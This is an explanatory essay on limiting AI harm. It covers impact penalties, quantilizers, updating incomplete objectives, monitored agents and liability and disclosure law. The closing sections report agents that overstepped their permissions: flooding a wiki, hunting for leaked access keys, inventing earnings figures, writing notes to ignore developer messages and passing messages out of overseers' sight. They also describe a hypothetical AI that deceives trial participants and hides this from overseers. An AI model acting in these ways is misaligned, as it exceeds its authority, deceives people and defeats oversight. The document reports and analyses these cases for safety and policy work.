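Penalising each system for its own impact doesn't limit the combined impact of many systems. Suppose a town has 10,000 delivery robots, and each makes pedestrians wait one extra second a day at a busy crossing. Each robot compares the town with how it would be without that one robot and finds almost no difference, but together the robots add nearly three hours of waiting a day. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence, but they describe this as a patch for one problem and warn that people may stop patching because they have run out of ideas rather than because the system is safe.

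The measure can also miss a single system's changes if each is too small to register. Relative reachability avoids this when it counts every lost state, but that is possible only in a grid world. A designer who uses a sample of goals or facts instead will miss any slow change that affects none of them.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

Another way to limit harm is to make the system's choices less extreme. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks them by how well they serve its objective and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.05, it picks from the best 5%.

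MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a person and a maximiser. It also answers the worry that a system that settles for good-enough results might build a maximiser, because that would be a very effective way to get them. A quantilizer will rarely do this if people would rarely do it.

The method comes with a limit on expected harm. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in ordinary behaviour, *P*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer, and *c*(*a*) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer picks from a group whose total ordinary probability is *q*, so it multiplies the probability of each action in the group by at most 1/*q* and drops the rest:

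*P*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q* for every action, and therefore

Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The left side of the second line is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. With *q* at 0.05, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 20 times that of ordinary behaviour. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

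An earlier example had 999 plans with correct scores, worth between 0 and 90 points, and one worthless plan with a mistaken score of 100. If all 1,000 plans are equally ordinary, a quantilizer gets these results:

| *q* | Chance of choosing the worthless plan | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any ordinary plan) | 0.1% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 67 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 85 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 86 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 81 |
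| 0.001 (the top plan only) | 100% | 0 |

At 0.05, the quantilizer gets nearly all the available value. Its chance of choosing the worthless plan is 20 times the ordinary chance, the most the limit allows, whereas a maximiser would always choose that plan.

A quantilizer's limit is stricter than the KL penalty in language-model training. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that both keep a system near some base behaviour. But as an earlier example showed, a KL penalty can let a model give a mistakenly high-scoring answer once in a thousand responses instead of once in a billion. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.05 could raise that rate to at most one in 50 million. The same commenter explains that if designers know only that some base behaviour keeps the possible harm low on average, no other method can get more reward for the same worst-case limit.

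### Where the limit is weak

A 20-fold increase in a small chance of disaster is often unacceptable, even though a 20-fold increase in a small harm may be acceptable. In an earlier example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster per action added up to about 31% within a year. If ordinary actions carry that risk and a quantilizer makes disaster 20 times as likely, the yearly chance is above 99.9%. The quantilizer would do this only if disastrous actions scored well, as they do when the objective ignores the disaster and risky actions are profitable. For example, a trader who takes reckless risks may be among the top 5% in most years.

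The choice of base behaviour is therefore crucial. *When to use quantilization* supports using human behaviour because people who write an objective may forget some failures, but can be expected to account for mistakes they often make themselves. This expectation is reasonable for mistakes people recognise, but less so for habits that harm others, because the people writing the objective may not see those habits as mistakes.

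According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps in a row, and people take each step one time in 20. People would complete the sequence about once in 3.2 million attempts. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.05 could make the disaster certain by taking each step every time, if each is in the top 5% when its turn comes. Each decision makes a step at most 20 times more likely than it is in ordinary behaviour, but over five decisions these increases multiply to a factor of 3.2 million.

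The designer can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, which keeps the total harm within 20 times the ordinary level. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version that chooses a complete policy in this way. But ranking whole plans requires a distribution over everything people might do in a long project, and few people have carried out the projects that designers most want to hand over. Forethought says in a newsletter discussion that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

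### Freezing and updating an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems on over-optimisation describe a robot that pursues one incomplete objective for ever. In the same paper, they examine what happens if designers change that arrangement.

Their first remedy is to freeze everything the objective leaves out. In the recommendation service, the objective rewards revenue and engagement, which started at 2 each, and omits diversity and well-being, which started at 6 each. If the robot can't change diversity or well-being, it can use only the spare resources, which are enough to raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each. Utility then rises from 16 to 19.5 instead of ending at 14.1.

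Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility if the robot holds constant everything the proxy leaves out. But the robot then has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed. Impact measures are attempts to do this, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that a reliable one will remain difficult to develop.

Their second remedy is to let people look at the world at regular intervals and then switch the robot off, leave its objective alone, or give it a new one. This guarantees nothing by itself. In the worst case, the robot destroys a million points of well-being to gain a thousandth of a point of revenue. Its objective rewards this because revenue, the proxy, has gone up, and the robot can do it before anyone first looks. Since people can't rule out such a robot, the plan with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately and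 gain nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a more useful result by assuming that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers a neglected attribute only as much as necessary to increase a rewarded one. People should then reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. At first these are revenue and engagement, because there is little of either. Once all four attributes reach 5, no trade between them helps, and if the robot continues past that point, people should start rewarding diversity and well-being instead. As long as people keep updating the objective this way, each small step makes them better off.

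The steps stay small only if the robot changes the world little between people's checks. Suppose people review the service once a week and measure change as the straight-line distance moved in the four attributes.

| Speed of the robot | What people find at their reviews |
|---|---|
| Half a unit a day | Utility of 19.8 after one week and 19.5 after two, just past the peak |
| Five units a day | Utility of 14.1 after one week, because the robot finished in under three days |

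The objective and the reviewers are the same in both rows, but in the second row people are already worse off than at the start by the time of their first review. A faster robot requires faster reviews, and some real reviews are slow. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip that one of its models sent to the police, while an AI agent can send a tip in seconds. Companies could slow their agents down, for example by holding certain actions until someone approves them, but they would lose some of the speed that makes the agents valuable.

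Combining both remedies gives the strongest result. At each review, people reward only the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, and the robot keeps the rest unchanged. In the model, this eventually leads to the best possible state. The combination requires everything the separate remedies require, and people must also know how much each attribute currently matters to them. It also depends on the robot not interfering with the reviews, which is an assumption of the model.

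### A cap instead of a price

Under the penalties above, a large enough reward can always outweigh additional harm. In constrained optimisation, the designer instead tells the system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping expected harm below a fixed level.

Suppose a robot loses 10 points for each vase it breaks and gains 8 points for the time this saves. It breaks none. If a new contract raises the value of the time to 12 points, it breaks every vase in its way. With a cap of one vase a year, it breaks at most one, however much the time is worth. The video company could likewise maximise viewing time on condition that viewers' average sleep falls by no more than ten minutes. To protect everyone, though, the limit would have to apply to each viewer separately, since an average fall of ten minutes across 100 viewers could mean that five of them each lose more than three hours.

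A cap works only for harms that the designer has thought of and can measure. Turner and colleagues chose a penalty partly because nobody can list every relevant constraint. General caps on change are too rigid. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette, which a rule against irreversible acts would forbid, even when people want one, because it requires breaking eggs. Caps are therefore best for a few serious and well-understood harms, and a general penalty can cover the rest.

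*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) combines the two for AI agents. AUP is hard to run on a language model because it requires calculating the best the agent could do on every auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati replace those calculations with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing or asking a person.

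For example, suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and three overseers score its options for scope, safety and style.

| Option | Value to the agent | Overseers' scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | 0 | 8, 9, 7 | 0 |
| Make a small repair | 6 | 7, 9, 7 | 1 |
| Rewrite the login system too | 10 | 2, 4, 6 | 12 |

The agent chooses the option for which value minus λ times the penalty is highest. If λ is 0.2, it rewrites the login system. At 0.5 it makes the small repair, and above 6 it asks a person.

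Instead of fixing λ in advance, the method adjusts it after every action to keep the rate of harm near a chosen target α:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss ranges from 0 for a harmless action to 1 for a harmful one, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5% and η is 1, each harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05. These changes balance when one action in 20 is harmful. If harm were more frequent, λ would keep rising until the agent always chose the cautious option. The harm rate over T actions is α + (net rise in λ)/(ηT), so if λ never rises more than 10 above its starting value, the rate over 1,000 actions is at most 6%.

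Overman and Bayati tested the method on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and found that weak overseers could restrain a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of games that record unethical choices, the method greatly reduced violations while the agent kept its reward. The rate of violations was close to the target in both tests.

This answers Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about how heavily to penalize impact, provided that the harm is small enough to learn from. The method assumes that the cautious option is safe, which it may not be for a system that drives a car or treats patients. Someone also has to notice and record each harm, so the method doesn't limit the rate of unnoticed harms. λ rises only after something has gone wrong. A target of 5% may be fine for clumsy software repairs, but if the harm can't be undone, the system becomes more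 careful too late.

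## Limiting harm through law and outside oversight

The owners of the video service could act this week to limit how much sleep their viewers lose, but they would give up advertising revenue, and the viewers who slept better would pay them nothing. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar case in which Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation but carries on because the harm falls on other people. Economists call this an external cost.

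### Making the firm pay

A hypothetical firm can release a system that earns it $10 million and costs outsiders $30 million. It can also spend $4 million on a safer version that does a tenth of the damage.

| The firm's choice | Firm's gain | Outsiders' loss | Total for everyone | Firm's result if it pays for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release the system | 10 | 30 | −20 | −20 |
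| Release the safer version | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A firm that pays for none of the harm releases the original system, but having to compensate outsiders leads it to release the safer version, which is also the best choice for everyone together. This works even if no regulator knows that a safer version is possible.

Liability can work even when victims recover only part of their losses. If they recover a fifth, the firm makes 4 from the original system and 5.4 from the safer one, so it still chooses the safer one. If they recover only a tenth, it makes 7 from the original and 5.7 from the safer one, so it chooses the original. If there were no safer version, victims would have to recover more than a third of their losses to deter the firm from releasing the original.

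*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability should be the main way of governing the most advanced AI. Tort law lets injured people sue for damages. Under negligence rules, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil prefers strict liability because reasonable care requires only well-established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A company that expects to pay for every harm has a reason to look for better precautions.

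Negligence law may require more than Weil suggests. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that US courts ask what practice would have been reasonable, not just what is common in the industry, so voluntary standards for managing AI risk may already have some legal effect. But outsiders have to find out what the company did, and the same paper argues that secrecy in AI development makes companies' safety claims difficult or impossible to check.

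### Diffuse harm

If 30 million viewers each lose a dollar's worth of sleep, the total harm is as large as in the example, but no single viewer has a reason to hire a lawyer. They could sue together, but they would have to show that the service had kept them up and that they wouldn't have stayed up anyway. The patients who missed a place in the hospital's programme had an even harder problem, because they couldn't know that a different algorithm would have picked them.

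Some harms don't entitle anyone to damages even when the cause is known. Weil's examples include political disinformation, election interference, and harms at the end of a long causal chain. If Meta published a model, Chinese companies learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed out something dangerous to stay ahead, no court would hold Meta responsible for the resulting harm.

Weil says a tax is better than liability for harms like climate change, where the damage is diffuse but people can measure each ton of carbon. He expects harm from AI to be more concentrated and easier to trace. That seems right for a model that helps someone build a weapon, but the harm from a social media feed seems more diffuse and harder to trace. A tax on feeds would also be hard to design, because a viewer might spend an hour on a film she loved or on clips she regrets watching.

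### Harm larger than the firm can pay

A company worth $20 billion can't lose more than $20 billion, however much damage it does. If its system has a one-in-500 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $2 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $40 million. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether the leading AI companies would be judgment-proof against a claim of about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could cover. Insurance can't help with a disaster that leaves no working courts.

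Weil proposes charging for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. It divides this among the participants, awarding each $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

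This would make the company pay for a risk it could otherwise ignore, but only after the right kind of accident. If only one in ten equally risky systems had such an accident, companies would on average pay a tenth of the expected cost, unless courts made the awards ten times larger. Weil acknowledges that his proposal works badly if these smaller accidents, which he calls warning shots, are unlikely.

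Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, has four objections:

- This use of punitive damages is unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process.
- Accidents that are a good guide to the risk of catastrophe may be hard to find.
- Courts' estimates of that risk would be improvised and would vary widely.
- The signal to companies would be so noisy that they might find lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

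The legal objection is serious because the punitive award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy due process. Traditional doctrine also requires malice or recklessness. Weil accepts that these barriers are formidable, but says state courts or legislatures could change the doctrine. He answers the third objection better, arguing that any policy to reduce the risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed, while a regulator has to make one beforehand.

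The accidents are a proxy for the risk of catastrophe, so a company could eliminate them without reducing the risk much. For example, an AI trained never to cheat on a clinical trial might still cheat when the stakes were higher. Weil concedes this problem in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says the damages should depend heavily on how closely the accidents correlate with the risk.

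Trout would charge companies before anything goes wrong. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the risk of disaster as estimated by a survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would reward people for answers that turn out to be more common than others predicted, so honest answers would score best if most of the others are honest. The money would help fund safety research. By contrast, the fees the US government charged nuclear plants depended on a plant's maximum power, so they gave operators no reason to take more care once it was built.

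A companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), would hold developers strictly liable for catastrophes but cap what they owe, also on the nuclear model. It defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. Weil rejects the nuclear comparison because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would do the same for a very capable AI. He would rather require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, so that a developer who couldn't persuade an insurer to cover a model or raise enough capital couldn't release it.

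*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives lawsuits a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for such lawsuits in the meantime. But in an extract in The ALI Adviser, Ramakrishnan calls liability inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse", and notes how heavily society relies on AI developers to discover the risks. A developer that investigates a danger and records its findings may be creating evidence that can be used against it. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce the risks in advance.

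### A duty to look for harm

The European Union already has a law of this kind for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 of its Digital Services Act requires them to assess their systemic risks every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to elections, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and the assessment must consider the recommendation system. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, which can include changing the recommendation system. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

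This deals with several of the problems that defeat a lawsuit. The video viewer wouldn't have to find a lawyer or prove that she lost a job because of the service, and the harm would count even if each person's share were small. However, the platform writes the first assessment of itself, and independent auditors then check its compliance every year. The Act also doesn't specify how much lost sleep is too much. If Piccardi and colleagues are right that X could show people fewer hostile posts with little effect on their use of it, that measure would be easy to call reasonable. Measures that greatly reduce a platform's viewing time will be harder to agree on.

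TikTok has faced both kinds. In April 2024 it launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave people points for watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission opened a case because TikTok hadn't assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and 105 days after the case began the Commission accepted its binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

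The other case, which the Commission opened in February 2024, concerns the main app. It took almost two years to reach a preliminary finding, in February 2026, that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations broke the law. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night. TikTok rejected the finding. At that stage it could still contest the case or offer commitments, and the Commission could impose a fine only in a final decision. The contrast between the two cases isn't surprising, since TikTok could easily give up a new rewards scheme but not its feed.

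### Where developers draw the line

AI developers' own safety frameworks mostly start at a much higher level of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave examples of catastrophe with almost the same figures. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

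OpenAI uses a lower threshold for legal purposes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident.

| Case | Meets the 2025 figures | Meets the legal figures |
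|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack does $400 billion of damage | Yes | Yes |
| A cyberattack does $5 billion of damage | No | Yes |
| An error kills 40 patients in one hospital | No | No |
| The same error kills one patient in each of 500 hospitals | No | Only if it counts as one incident |
| A hundred million people lose an hour's sleep a night | No | No |

For OpenAI to track a dangerous capability most closely, the harm must be not only large enough but also plausible, measurable, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, might not meet that last condition for years, until people could no longer reverse it. Manipulation of public opinion is on the legal list but not among the three areas the 2025 framework tracks, and OpenAI says its method for assessing it is at an early stage. The newsletter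 thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it needs an approach broader than the current Preparedness Framework.

Below these lines, oversight falls to the developer's ordinary safety teams, the courts, and whichever regulator covers the activity, such as a medical regulator for a diagnostic tool. The EU code does apply below them after a serious incident. Developers who sign it must report a death involving their model within ten days, and serious harm to someone's health within fifteen. Nothing comparable would apply in the tired viewer's case, except the Digital Services Act if the service is big enough.

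### Reporting what went wrong

Many incidents harm nobody seriously but reveal that a system is misaligned. Companies have been largely free to decide whether to disclose them, which is one reason METR's count of incidents doesn't measure how common they are. In September 2026, one such case at OpenAI became public. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found about 17,000 posts by the company's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* adds that two anonymous sources told Reuters OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't disclosed the episode, denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and promised to set disclosure rules.

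OpenAI published its framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16, together with six reports. The framework covers behaviour such as new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with one another or evade oversight. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the cases. One unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore developer messages, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. Another searched public code for other people's leaked access keys, failed to get the company earnings data it was looking for, and made up the figures. Agents also used an internal software store as a message board, although they were meant to be training separately.

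Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks.

| Track | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

OpenAI's tracks sort incidents by how much investigation they need, so the company could disclose a serious incident it understands sooner than a trivial one it doesn't. METR's scales grade how far the agent overstepped and how hard it tried to hide this, but not how much harm it did. Incidents on OpenAI's slowest track are also the most likely to involve outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face did, though the company says it may publish an early notice while it investigates. Waiting is sometimes justified, for example when a security flaw hasn't been fixed yet.

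The deadlines also can't help until someone notices and flags the behaviour. The earliest of the six incidents took place in October 2025, so the public heard about it about eleven months later.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's reporting process "remains internal and voluntary", but called it a step in the right direction that could push other developers to do the same (ABC News, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). OpenAI chooses what to report, and an employee who disagrees can appeal only to the company's senior leadership. Fried and Sabin report that some security experts complain that basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agreed, but said that models had also improved faster than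 the company expected. Chen said OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standards, and hoped its reports would inform future regulation.

California's law already requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that hid a mistake in a spreadsheet would probably not qualify, and 17,000 posts on an abandoned wiki might not either. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

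Disclosure and liability can also work against each other. Weil's punitive damages depend on warning shots becoming public, but a company that faced a $2 billion award for disclosing a warning shot would have a strong reason to stop reporting them voluntarily. A legislature that wanted both disclosure and liability would have to make reporting compulsory and punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.
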